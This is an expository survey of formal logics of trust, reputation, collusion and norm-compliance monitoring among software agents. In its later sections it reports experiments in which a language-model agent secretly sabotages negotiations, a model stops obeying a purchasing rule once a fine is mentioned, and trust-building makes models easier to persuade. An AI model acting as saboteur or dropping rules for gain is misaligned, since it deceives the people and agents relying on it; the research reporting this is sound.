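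1. the buyer has the goal of possessing the product;
2. the buyer believes that the seller is capable of sending it;
3. the buyer believes that the seller has the power to achieve the goal by sending it;
4. the buyer believes that the seller intends to send it.

The second and third conditions differ because a seller with the wrong address can post a parcel but cannot get it to the buyer by doing so. Power here means practical power exercised through one particular action.

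Many economists and game theorists instead equate trust with the probability that the other agent will do what one wants. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that the same probability can call for different responses. A buyer who doubts a delivery because the post is unreliable should pay for a courier, but if the doubt is about the seller's honesty, a courier won't help and withholding payment might. The probability also has to be based on evidence, and the number alone cannot explain why some evidence is relevant and some is not. A father who worries about the young man walking his daughter home, for example, asks about the man's character rather than the colour of his car.

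### The definition in modal logic

Herzig and colleagues translate each condition into modal logic. Let the buyer be agent 1 and the seller agent 2, and let the only action be sending the product. B₁φ again means that agent 1 believes φ. Three operators are new:

- Pref₁φ: agent 1 prefers φ to be true.
- After₂φ: φ is true after every possible way for agent 2 to send the product.
- Does₂φ: agent 2 is about to send the product, and φ will be true afterwards.

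The symbol ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true and ⊥ for one that is always false.

| Condition | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| goal | Pref₁◇*has* | the buyer prefers futures in which it eventually has the product |
| capability | B₁¬After₂⊥ | the buyer believes that the seller can send it |
| power | B₁After₂*has* | the buyer believes that if the seller sends it, the buyer will have it |
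| intention | B₁Pref₂Does₂⊤ | the buyer believes that the seller prefers to send it now |

The capability formula works because nothing can make ⊥ true, so After₂⊥ holds only if the seller cannot send the product. In that case After₂*has* also holds, since there is no way of sending the product that fails to deliver it. Without the capability condition, a buyer could count as trusting a seller who cannot send the product.

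If we assume that agents do what they both intend and are able to do, the four conditions imply that the buyer expects to get the product. The buyer may still not get it, because its beliefs may be false.

The definition allows too many goals. Everyone prefers futures in which the tautology ⊤ is true, and sending the product always leads to ⊤. The first and third conditions therefore hold automatically for the goal ⊤, so anyone who expects the seller to send the product counts as trusting the seller to do so. Herzig and colleagues mention a standard remedy of requiring that the truster does not already believe the goal to be true. They also note that power should arguably include the trustee's own knowledge, for the same reason as in the example of the thief and the safe.

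### Prediction, hope and reliance

Removing one condition at a time shows what each contributes.

| What changes | What is left |
|---|---|
| the buyer does not want the product | a prediction that the seller will send it |
| the buyer is unsure whether the seller has any in stock | confidence in the seller's good intentions |
| the buyer is unsure whether the parcel will arrive | an expectation that the seller will act, but not that the goal will be achieved |
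| the buyer is unsure whether the seller means to send it | at most a hope |

The truster need not have thought about the goal. *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments* (Nygren 2015) gives an example from Castelfranchi and Falcone in which one person trusts another to pay taxes without having made this an explicit goal. The goal becomes apparent if the truster gets angry after learning that the other person has not paid.

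Hope is harder to separate from trust. Nygren writes that Castelfranchi and Falcone see the difference as one of degree, with someone who hopes being less certain of the other agent. A logic in which an agent either believes something or does not can only separate the two by setting a threshold of certainty.

Nygren distinguishes a lack of trust, where the truster has no opinion of the other agent, from distrust, where it believes that the agent is incapable or unwilling. In mistrust, the truster believes that the agent is able and willing to bring about the opposite of the goal. A program that records only "not trusted" cannot distinguish a new seller from a known fraud.

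Reliance combines trust with the belief that one needs the other agent, or at least does better with its help, and the wish that this agent do the job. Delegation is the resulting act, such as placing an order. An agent with a free choice delegates only to agents it trusts, but the delivery robot in a building with a single lift may have to call the lift even if it doubts that the lift will come. Trust also doesn't always lead to delegation, since a buyer can trust ten sellers and order from only one.

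### Trust now and trust in general

The four conditions describe occurrent trust, which concerns an action here and now. But a customer who needs nothing today may still trust a shop. Herzig and colleagues call this dispositional trust. The truster only has to leave open that it will have the goal one day, and it believes that from now on three conditional statements will hold:

- If the seller is well and has some address for the buyer, the seller can send the product.
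- If the address is correct and the post is not on strike, sending the product will get it to the buyer.
- If the seller believes that the buyer has ordered and paid, the seller will intend to send it.

Herzig and colleagues prove that a truster moves from dispositional to occurrent trust once it has the goal and believes that all three "if" parts are true. The proof uses little more than two principles, that whatever holds from now on holds now and that agents believe the logical consequences of their beliefs.

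The conditionals are ordinary "if *p* then *q*" statements, so they hold if *p* is never true. Suppose a buyer believes that a seller is willing to post parcels only during postal strikes. The buyer can believe all three conditionals, and so have dispositional trust in the seller, even though it could never expect a parcel. Herzig and colleagues suggest requiring the truster to consider it possible that the goal and all three "if" parts will be true together.

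### Expecting obedience

The third conditional depends on why the seller would act. *Trust and Norms in the Context of Computer Security* (Lorini and Demolombe, 2008) distinguishes trust in a trustee's motivational disposition from trust in its normative disposition. Herzig and colleagues express the difference by changing the "if" part of the conditional. A willing seller intends to send the product if it believes that the buyer wants it to, while an obedient seller does so if it believes that it is obliged to. Trust based on obedience is called norm-based trust.

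Norm-based trust lets agents rely on strangers. In the tunnel example, the eastbound train can ensure that it gets through only if the westbound train obeys the law, and it can count on this without assuming that the westbound train cares about the eastbound train's timetable. But this trust depends on what the trustee believes its obligations are. A purchasing program that always honours valid contracts will not pay if it believes the contract is void.

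The formula does not quite capture obedience as a motive. A seller that always sends its products purely for profit also sends them whenever it believes it is obliged to, so it counts as obedient. To find out whether the obligation affects the seller's behaviour, the truster would have to consider what the seller would do without the obligation. This matters when sending the products is no longer profitable, because a seller motivated only by profit then has no reason to send them.

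### Reputation

Herzig and colleagues define reputation with the same components as dispositional trust, but replace the truster with a group. An agent has a reputation for an action if the group believes that, under suitable conditions, the agent would be capable of performing it, willing to do so and able to achieve a group goal by it. Group goals include the group's norms and standards. The goal matters here too, since it would be odd to say that someone has a reputation for drinking coffee after lunch if nobody cares whether they do.

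In this sense, a group believes something if its members publicly accept it. Each member then believes that the group believes it, but need not believe it personally. A seller can therefore have an excellent reputation in a market where every buyer privately doubts the seller, so a program should store what it has heard about an agent separately from its own opinion. Many reputation systems keep much less information than the definition requires. Herzig and colleagues classify eBay's system as collective, but find that it does not record which action, goal or conditions a reputation concerns.

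### Trust without beliefs about minds

Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, objects that cognitive definitions presume more elaborate beliefs and plans than agents may actually have. Singh instead makes trust a basic operator. T(*r*, *u*) means that the truster trusts the trustee to bring about *u* if *r* holds, and the logic leaves open what this trust is based on. A characteristic axiom describes how trust becomes active:

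T(*r* ∧ *s*, *u*) ∧ *r* → T(*s*, *u*)

Suppose a customer trusts a café to provide coffee if the customer orders and pays. Once the customer has ordered, the trust is conditional only on payment, and after payment it is unconditional. Under another axiom, the trust ends when the coffee arrives, because the customer has nothing left to expect.

Rules of this kind suit a designer who wants to specify who depends on whom before anyone has written the agents. They don't help an agent decide whether to trust the café.

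Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2024), in *Support + Belief = Decision Trust*, present a logic called SBTrust that addresses this question through evidence. "φ supports ψ" means that ψ is true in all the most likely situations where φ is true. An agent trusts ψ on the basis of φ if it believes φ and believes that φ supports ψ. The evidence may be a review score, a marketplace's rules or the seller's intentions, so no single theory of trust has to cover every case. One of the principles of the logic is that evidence that supports two claims separately also supports them together:

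(φ supports ψ) ∧ (φ supports χ) → (φ supports ψ ∧ χ)

Trust is different from high probability. Suppose a customer knows that exactly one of 1,000 vendors is a fraud, but not which one. If all are equally suspect, each vendor is honest with probability 0.999. But the customer cannot trust every vendor on this basis, because they would then have to believe that all 1,000 are honest, and they know that one is not.

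Aldini and colleagues reject another common principle, cautious monotonicity. A defective item supports the conclusions that the vendor is unreliable and that, given the marketplace's rules, the customer will get a refund. By cautious monotonicity, a defective item followed by a refund would still support the conclusion that the vendor is unreliable. They think it should not, since a refund counts in the vendor's favour.

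Their model of this case has a price, however. It contains three situations, all with a defective item:

| Situation | Refund | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | unreliable |
| B | no | unreliable |
| C | yes | reliable |

A is more likely than B, and B is more likely than C, but A and C are not comparable. After the refund rules out B, no remaining possibility is more likely than C, so the customer no longer has to conclude that the vendor is unreliable. If "more likely than" were transitive, as one would expect, A would be more likely than C and the distrust would remain.

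SBTrust also doesn't represent a goal or a trustee. In it, a customer with a defective item "trusts" that the vendor is unreliable. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, this is only an unwelcome prediction.

### Trusting what others report

The four conditions fit trust in someone to deliver something better than trust in someone to report something. Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, point out that if the action is telling the truster something, the truster's goal becomes believing it. A patient who trusts a doctor to report a serious illness would then have to want to believe they have it. This problem doesn't arise if the patient's goal is to know whether they have the illness.

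Leturc and Bonnet study trust in sincerity. If agent 1 trusts agent 2 to be sincere about *p*, agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes *p*, but need not believe *p* itself. A detective can therefore trust the sincerity of two witnesses who contradict each other, because honest people make mistakes, but not the sincerity of a witness who contradicts themselves.

In Jiang, Naumov and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs*, the order of explanation is reversed, and beliefs result from trust in sources of data. The example is a tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press account in April 2013, reporting two explosions in the White House. Within two minutes the S&P 500 index had fallen by 0.95%, and one trader blamed automated trading programs. The model has three possible worlds:

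| World | Content of the tweet | White House | Is the tweet trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a wedding | safe | yes |
| 2 (actual) | two explosions | safe | no |
| 3 | two explosions | attacked | yes |

An agent that trusts a source ignores the worlds where the source is untrustworthy. Before the tweet appears, a trading program that trusts the agency considers only worlds 1 and 3 possible, so it has no opinion about whether there has been an attack. The tweet rules out world 1, and the program now believes there has been an attack. The hackers, who knew the tweet's content beforehand, could predict this belief.

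If Bφ means "trust in these sources leads to the belief φ", the Trust axiom is B(Bφ → φ). An agent that trusts its sources believes that whatever they lead it to believe is true, so it cannot regard its own trust as misplaced, even when that trust is misplaced. If the trading program also had a reliable camera showing that the White House was safe, no possible world would be left in which the tweet was trustworthy. The program would then believe everything, including contradictions, until it stopped trusting the tweet. Jiang and colleagues leave open how agents should revise their trust.

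Their model-checking algorithm takes polynomial time, even though the number of possible sets of published data is exponential. It evaluates each part of a formula only for the one set of data relevant to that part.

### Vulnerability and betrayal

Some theorists think that trust requires vulnerability. Castelfranchi and Falcone discuss a game-theoretic definition in which trusting someone gives that person a selfish reason to let the truster down. A buyer who pays in advance fits this definition, because the seller could keep the money and not deliver. The definition leaves out cases where the agents share a goal. Two robots that carry an oxygen tank together both want it to arrive, but each still has to trust the other to hold its end.

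Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that relying on somebody always involves risk, if only of wasted effort. They place this risk in the decision to rely, where an agent weighs its trust against the risk it will accept. This seems right, since a football fan may want a striker to score and believe that she can and will, without having any money at stake. Calling this attitude trust is harmless as long as we don't confuse it with a bet.

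A more serious difficulty is that all four conditions can hold even when a failure to act would not be a betrayal. The philosopher Annette Baier gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. They wanted to know the time, and they believed that Kant could take his usual walk, that they could tell the time from it, and that he intended to go. The four conditions were therefore met, but if Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours would have felt disappointed rather than betrayed.

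The missing element is that Kant owed them nothing. If he had promised to walk past at a fixed time, they could have expected him to keep the promise because he felt obliged to, which is norm-based trust. Singh's logic can also express the difference, because it has a separate operator for commitments. Trust is misplaced if the trustee never delivers, but a trustee that never made a commitment has not failed to comply with one. (Singh's formula for misplaced trust needs an added "eventually". As printed, it is true of all active trust, since trust ends once the trustee delivers.)

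A model of trust that includes commitments still leaves out how people react to betrayal. Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen, in *Relation of Trust and Social Emotions*, connect trust with anger and distrust with gratitude in a logic that includes norms, and report behavioural evidence for both connections. A program that only has to choose a supplier doesn't need such emotions, but it needs a record of commitments if it must later hold the supplier to account.

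### When intentions are hidden

According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, a truster must have a "theory of the mind" of the trustee. This is hard when the trustee is a program that another firm runs. Observed behaviour may not reveal a stable intention either. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, for example, Gemini 3 Flash no longer reliably obeyed a rule once the prompt mentioned a small fine. An observer would not have predicted this by assuming that the model intended to obey or that it intended to save money.

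One reply is that trust requires a belief about what the agent will do, but not about what it intends. We trust an alarm clock to wake us without supposing that it wants to, and Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Trust* (2020) explicitly includes trust in instruments and technologies. In the formal definition, we can replace the belief that the seller intends to send the product with the belief that the seller will send it, B₁Does₂⊤. The capability condition then becomes redundant, because an agent can do whatever it does.

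This simpler definition is enough for deciding whether to order. It is less useful for deciding what to do about a seller the buyer doubts, because it no longer distinguishes a seller that cannot deliver from one that will not. A fine may get an unwilling seller to deliver, but not one that has nothing in stock.

In *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust*, Genco (2024) bases trust in programs on evidence. To trust a program with a task, an agent must know that there is a justification for believing that the program is suitable. A justification here is more like evidence in court than a mathematical proof. An agent may therefore trust software from an official website but not a pirated copy with the same code, because it does not know that the two are the same.

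Past behaviour is incomplete evidence of an agent's intentions. An honest seller would deliver a hundred small orders on time, but so would one that is waiting for an order large enough to be worth stealing. A buyer that cannot tell these sellers apart can reduce its risk, for instance by paying through a service that holds the money until the product arrives. Castelfranchi and Falcone observe that an agent needs less trust in the other agent when the environment is safer. The buyer now has to trust the payment service instead, which may be easier if many others have already used it for large sums.

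## Measuring trust

A buyer that trusts a seller still has to decide how much money to risk. That depends on how likely the seller is to deliver and how much the buyer would lose if the seller didn't, so a yes-or-no belief isn't enough. The buyer can estimate the probability of delivery from a model of the seller's goals or from the seller's past behaviour.

### The trust game

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) uses a game in which Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the combined $15 into $40 and either splits it equally with her or keeps it all.

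| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| Alice withholds | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

If both care only about money, Alice can predict the result by working backwards from Bob's choice. If she invests, Bob gets 40 by keeping and 20 by sharing, so he would keep and leave her with nothing. She therefore withholds, and both end up worse off than if she had invested and he had shared.

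Now suppose Alice is unsure what Bob wants and thinks he will share with probability *p*. Investing earns her 20*p* dollars on average and withholding earns 10, so she should invest if *p* is at least 1/2. This assumes that she cares only about expected money. If she needs the $10 for rent, she should invest only if *p* is higher than that.

Bob may also value being trusted. In a second version of the game, his payoff rises by 5 if he shares and falls by 20 if he keeps. He now gets 25 from sharing and 20 from keeping, so he shares and Alice invests. It is still a Nash equilibrium for Alice to withhold and Bob to plan to keep, since Bob loses nothing by planning to keep money he never receives. But he would have no reason to carry out that plan if Alice did invest.

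### Trust computed from goals and intentions

Huang and colleagues' logic, PRTL\* (probabilistic rational temporal logic), derives such probabilities from a model of the trustee's mind. Following Castelfranchi and Falcone, they base trust on beliefs about what the trustee can and will do. Their models are stochastic games in which every agent also has goals and an intention, which is a plan it is committed to. Agents cannot see each other's goals and intentions but can learn about them from actions.

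In the example, Alice is either active, in which case she invests with probability 0.9, or passive, in which case she invests with probability 0.3. Bob initially thinks she is active with probability 2/3. If she invests, Bayes' rule raises this to

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 0.6/0.7 = 6/7.

Bob is either an opportunist, who always keeps the money, or an investor, who is interested in long-term profit. An investor shares the money if his belief that Alice is active exceeds 0.7. Alice's decision to invest raises Bob's belief above this threshold.

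The logic has three ways to measure what Alice can expect from Bob. Each averages the probability of success over the situations she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks they are:

- Belief uses the probability of success that she herself expects in each situation.
- Competence trust assumes that Bob adopts the most helpful intention open to him.
- Disposition trust assumes the least helpful intention among those he might really adopt.

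Suppose Alice has invested and thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. She doesn't know the investor's exact rule, but guesses that an investor shares with probability 3/4. The last column shows Alice's average earnings from investing if each measure were the true probability that Bob shares.

| Measure | Bob is an investor | Bob is an opportunist | Average | Expected money |
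|---|---|---|---|---|
| competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 | $20 |
| disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | $10 |
| belief | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 | $7.50 |

Competence trust doesn't help Alice decide whether to invest, because nobody doubts that Bob is able to share. Disposition trust would leave her indifferent, but given her belief, she should withhold. She has to go by her belief, because the disposition value assumes that an investor would be certain to share, which she doesn't know. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest an alternative definition based on the truster's own expectations, which would also give 3/8 in this example.

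The logic also defines strong and weak dependence. Alice strongly depends on Bob if she considers the outcome too unlikely as things stand, but would consider it likely enough if he adopted a suitable intention. If she needs a 90% chance that he shares, she strongly depends on him, since her belief that he will share is 3/8 and her competence trust is 1. If a 30% chance is enough, she does not strongly depend on him, even though he could still keep everything. Weak dependence instead compares what she expects from Bob's choice of intention with the best she could achieve by changing her own intention.

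### Which trust formulas a machine can check

Model checking for PRTL\* is undecidable, even for formulas about one agent's beliefs. Those beliefs depend on everything the agent has observed, so even a model with few states can produce infinitely many beliefs. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which read a word and accept it with some probability. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an automaton accepts some word with at least a given probability, but a model checker for PRTL\* could. Which intentions agents will adopt is also undecidable if intentions depend on beliefs, as Bob's do.

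Huang and colleagues identify three decidable fragments:

| Fragment | Main restrictions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL\* | formulas look only a limited number of steps ahead, with limited nesting of beliefs and trust | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
| PRTL₁\* | one agent's beliefs and trust, without nesting; intentions do not depend on beliefs; beliefs must settle down in a certain way | PSPACE-complete |
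| PQRTL₁\* | formulas such as "once φ is true, the agent will probably become certain of it", where φ stays true | polynomial time |

They recommend the first as the basis for a tool. The second can express long-run properties, but both it and the third have restrictions that make them less practical.

### Learning from experience

Alice's estimates of 1/2 and 3/4 were assumptions. If she has dealt with Bob before, she can use his record. Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, summarises a record as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, give the usual formulas for *r* good and *s* bad encounters:

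- belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is the weight of the prior, so a truster without any evidence is completely uncertain. An opinion also has a base rate, which *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) defines as the probability that a claim is true in the absence of evidence. The expectation, or estimated probability of good behaviour, is the belief plus the product of the base rate and the uncertainty.

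After 8 good and 2 bad encounters, Alice's belief is 8/12 = 2/3, and her disbelief and uncertainty are each 2/12 = 1/6. With a base rate of 0.5, the expectation is 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.75. Investing would then earn her $15 on average.

| Good, bad | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100, 100 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 4, 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
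| 8, 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 80, 20 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

A stranger and an agent known to cheat half the time have the same expected trustworthiness. They should still be treated differently, because a small trial order would reveal a lot about the stranger and almost nothing about the known cheater.

With a base rate of 0.5, the expectation is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), the mean of a beta distribution. Reputation systems that use this formula are therefore known as beta reputation systems. In its simplest form, the score reacts slowly to a change in behaviour. A seller with 100 good deliveries can cheat 100 times before its score drops below 1/2. If older evidence instead loses 10% of its weight with each new encounter, seven bad deliveries in a row bring the score below 1/2. But uncertainty then never falls below 1/6, however long an honest seller's record is.

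### Discounting a recommendation

If Alice has never met Bob, she can ask Carol about him, but she has to discount Carol's opinion by how much she trusts Carol as a source. In Jøsang's standard rule, Alice multiplies Carol's belief and disbelief in Bob by her own belief in Carol, and the remainder becomes uncertainty.

Suppose Alice's opinion of Carol is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), written in the order belief, disbelief, uncertainty, and Carol's opinion of Bob is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

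| Part of Alice's opinion of Bob | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| belief | 2/3 × 0.8 | 0.53 |
| disbelief | 2/3 × 0.1 | 0.07 |
| uncertainty | 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 × 0.1 | 0.40 |

The expectation falls from Carol's 0.85 to 0.73. Trust also decreases along a chain of recommendations. If three sources pass a report along and each has a belief of 2/3 in the one before, as Alice has in Carol, Alice's belief is at most (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

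Under this rule, praise from a known liar leaves Alice uncertain. Cerutti and colleagues think that if a source is completely certain of a claim, Alice should believe the claim exactly as much as she trusts the source, so her distrust of the source becomes disbelief in the claim. This makes sense for a faulty sensor that often reports the opposite of the truth. It is riskier among competitors, since a seller with a bad reputation could harm a rival by praising it.

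Simulations tested four new discounting rules in networks of 50 agents. Each agent had a randomly chosen probability of telling the truth, and the chance that one agent had a link to another ranged from 5% to 25%. Agents first formed opinions of their direct contacts by asking between 2 and 29 questions. An exploring agent then asked its contacts about agents it did not know, and a contact that lied gave a random opinion. The simulations covered 12,500 explorations.

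| Median distance from the truth | Best new rule | Jøsang's rules |
|---|---|---|
| expectation only | 0.141 | 0.144 |
| all three parts of the opinion | 0.415 | 0.585 |

Cerutti and colleagues report improvements of 5% and 56%, but these figures compare how often and how strongly one method ranked ahead of the other. The median errors fell by about 2% and 29%. The second measure also favours rules that leave less uncertainty, because the true opinion has none. Alice's decision to invest depends only on the expectation, where the gain is tiny. The other three rules did slightly or clearly worse than Jøsang's. The new discounting rules came with a new rule for combining opinions, so the test doesn't show which of the two caused the difference in results.

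### False reports and collusion

Random lies do relatively little harm because they err in different directions, but real liars lie for a purpose. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulated markets, for example, bad agents used false reports to get rid of competitors.

Collusion is worse, because standard subjective logic treats every source as independent and adds up the evidence. Suppose Alice has had 2 good and 8 bad encounters with Bob, so her expectation is 0.25 and she would not invest. If some of Bob's friends, whom she trusts as much as Carol, each send her Carol's opinion, then each report, after discounting, adds about 2.67 good encounters and 0.33 bad ones to her evidence.

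| Friends who recommend Bob | Alice's expectation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.71 |

Three friends are enough to make investing look worthwhile. They could even be a single agent with three accounts.

Cerutti and colleagues' rule for combining opinions, though designed for another purpose, is a partial defence against copied opinions. It averages the opinions, weighting each by trust in its source, so if Alice has no other reports, ten copies of an opinion count no more than one. However, ten honest, independent witnesses who agree also count no more than one, and colluders can still dominate the average by outnumbering everyone else. A better defence is to find out whether the sources are independent, for instance by checking whether the same firm runs them. Alice cannot learn this from the opinions alone.

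### Trust scores for language-model agents

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a beta reputation system. Five agents negotiated over a project in a series of 20 games, and each deal needed support from four of them. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each game, the others updated their trust in one another by one of three methods. In the first, the model counted good and bad behaviour and the reputation system's formula computed the score. In the second, the model filled in a fixed rubric, and in the third it chose its own criteria.

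The table shows how often honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score, in games with two hard bargainers among them. The ranges cover agents with and without advice on using the scores.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|
| reputation formula | 89.5–95.4% for both |
| fixed rubric | 74.0–76.9% for Gemini, 95.5–97.4% for Grok |
| model's own criteria | 97.8–98.1% for Gemini, 75.1–89.2% for Grok |

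The formula was never the best method but was the most dependable. However, it left the saboteur's score at 0.42 to 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5, while honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents reported far less negative evidence about the saboteur than positive evidence about the others. A fixed rule such as "refuse to deal with anyone below 0.4" would therefore not have excluded the saboteur.

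Good scores did not automatically lead to more deals. These are the results for Grok in games with only one hard bargainer:

| What the agents received | Games that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| no scores | 45.5% |
| reputation scores without advice | 35.5% |
| the same scores with advice | 66.0% |
| advice, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| advice, with random scores | 55.5% |

The second and third rows use the same scores, so the gain of 30.5 percentage points comes from how the agents used them. Without advice, some honest agents took the saboteur's expected "no" as a sign that a deal was lost and rejected it too, although the four honest agents could have passed it on their own. Gemini gained less from trust than Grok, even though its scores were more accurate when it chose its own criteria. Two other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, already reached a deal in about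 95% of games without scores, so trust could hardly improve their results.

The experiment had only one saboteur, and all agents saw the same public record of each game, so it did not test collusion or second-hand reports.

Stronger models also seem good at judging sources. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models had to pick the most reliable of four peers based on a history of interactions. On a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked correctly more than 85% of the time. Two small Qwen 3 models were correct 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

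All these tests measure whether an agent's trust is accurate. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, asked whether different ways of measuring trust agree with each other. They first built up trust between two copies of a model, through friendly conversation or by telling one copy that the two had a long working relationship. Then they measured trust in three ways:

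- a questionnaire that psychologists use for couples and other close relationships
- investment games like Alice's, with budgets from $10 to $100,000
- whether the model changed its answer to a contentious question after hearing an argument from the other copy

Every way of building trust made the models easier to persuade, although the arguments stayed the same. But across these methods, the three kinds of measure had little correlation or a strongly negative one. Combining friendly conversation with a trusting prompt did the most for persuasion and the least for investment. With larger budgets, DeepSeek-V3 invested less after some of the trust-building.

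Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because investing requires a belief that the other agent will pay the money back, while accepting an argument requires a belief that the argument is right, and an agent can hold one belief without the other. The scoring may also have contributed, because if a model gave the most trusting answer at the start, its score could only go down. Still, a firm that wants to know whether its purchasing agent trusts suppliers too easily should test how the agent acts with realistic sums of money and with suppliers that try to persuade it, rather than rely on asking the agent.

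## Checking whether agents comply

A buyer uses trust to predict how a seller will behave, but whoever sets the rules of a marketplace also has to find out whether sellers follow them. Before the system runs, an engineer can try to prove that a model of the design never violates a norm. Once the system is running, a monitor can observe what the agents do and report violations.

### Proofs before, monitors during

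A proof, such as those used for the formulas of Normative Temporal Logic and the tests of robustness, covers every path of the model, but it is only as reliable as the model. A monitor checks only the path that occurs. It works without access to the agents' internals, so it can check programs that other firms keep secret. But it can report a violation only after it has happened.

Checking in advance can also find faults in the norms themselves. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a legislator drafting traffic rules for a city. The legislator might check whether the rules could ever force a driver both to grant and to deny another vehicle the right of way, or whether a gap exempts motorcycles from the speed limit. Searching for logical contradictions does not find every problem. For example, if one rule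 forbids crossing a red light and another forbids it but allows the driver to make up for it by paying a fine, it is unclear whether the two rules conflict. In 2013, several tools could search for conflicts, but their developers had tried them only on small cases.

According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, no design can prevent every violation of a legal norm. Some duties require a person to act, and software cannot make them do it. People also disagree about what a norm requires in a particular case. Systems therefore need a way to detect violations and respond to them.

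### A monitor for one delivery rule

Suppose a marketplace has the rule "deliver within three steps, otherwise refund". No monitor could report a violation of this rule, because the refund has no deadline and a seller that has done nothing for a thousand steps might still pay. We therefore add that the refund is due within two further steps, by step 5.

The monitor is an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one event at a time and looks up its next state in a table. The number in states D3, D2 and D1 is how many steps the seller has left to deliver, and the number in R2 and R1 is how many it has left to refund. Once the monitor reaches Fulfilled, Repaired or Violated, it stays there.

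| State | Seller delivers | Seller refunds | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Fulfilled | D2 | D2 |
| D2 | Fulfilled | D1 | D1 |
| D1 | Fulfilled | R2 | R2 |
| R2 | R1 | Repaired | R1 |
| R1 | Violated | Repaired | Violated |

Here is how the monitor judges three sellers, starting from D3:

| What the seller does | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivers at step 2 | D2 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
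| refunds at step 4 | D2 | D1 | R2 | Repaired | Repaired |
| does nothing | D2 | D1 | R2 | R1 | Violated |

The refund is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which begins when the monitor enters R2. Because Fulfilled and Repaired are separate states, the monitor records that the second seller missed its delivery. Constrained input/output logic loses this information.

With a deadline, the monitor can reach a final verdict of either compliance or violation. Without one, a monitor for "never reveal a customer's address" can report a violation but can never confirm compliance, because the seller might still reveal the address tomorrow. A monitor for "eventually deliver" can confirm compliance once the seller delivers, but it can never report a violation, because the seller might still deliver later.

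An engineer can also use the same automaton to prove in advance that the seller's program will comply. The engineer pairs each state of the program with each state of the monitor and uses the labelling algorithm to check that no path reaches Violated. If the program always refunds at step 4 when it has not delivered, the proof succeeds. But if the model omits the possibility that the bank's payment system fails for two steps, a real refund may still come too late, and only the running monitor will detect it.

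### What a monitor cannot see

The delivery monitor must observe both deliveries and refunds. Bulling, summarising work with Dastani and Knobbout, represents an imperfect monitor by the set of histories it cannot rule out after observing the system. The monitor reports a violation if all these histories violate the norm. A monitor is sound if every violation it reports is real, complete if it reports every real violation, and sufficient if it is both.

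Suppose one monitor sees only payments and another sees only the courier's records. The table shows which histories each of them leaves open.

| What happened | Payment monitor | Courier monitor | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivery on time | delivery or neither | delivery | delivery |
| refund on time | refund | refund or neither | refund |
| neither | delivery or neither | refund or neither | neither |

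Only the last history violates the rule. No monitor can detect the violation alone, because the seller may have complied in the way that monitor doesn't observe. Together, the monitors rule out every other history and so detect the violation.

Bulling's results show why neither monitor was enough alone. A monitor that detects a single yes-or-no fact is sufficient for a norm only if that fact holds in exactly the histories that comply, or in exactly those that don't. (Norms that all histories satisfy, or that all violate, are exceptions.) "The seller paid a refund" doesn't meet this condition, because honest sellers who deliver on time pay none. When formulas of linear temporal logic define the norm and the monitors, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a given monitor is sufficient, or whether some combination of the available monitors is.

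The monitor reports a violation only when every history consistent with its information is a violation. If the true history is always among these, the monitor is sound, though missing information can cause it to overlook some violations. But if the information is wrong, for example because the courier records a delivery to the wrong address, the monitor may exclude the true history and accuse an honest seller or clear a dishonest one.

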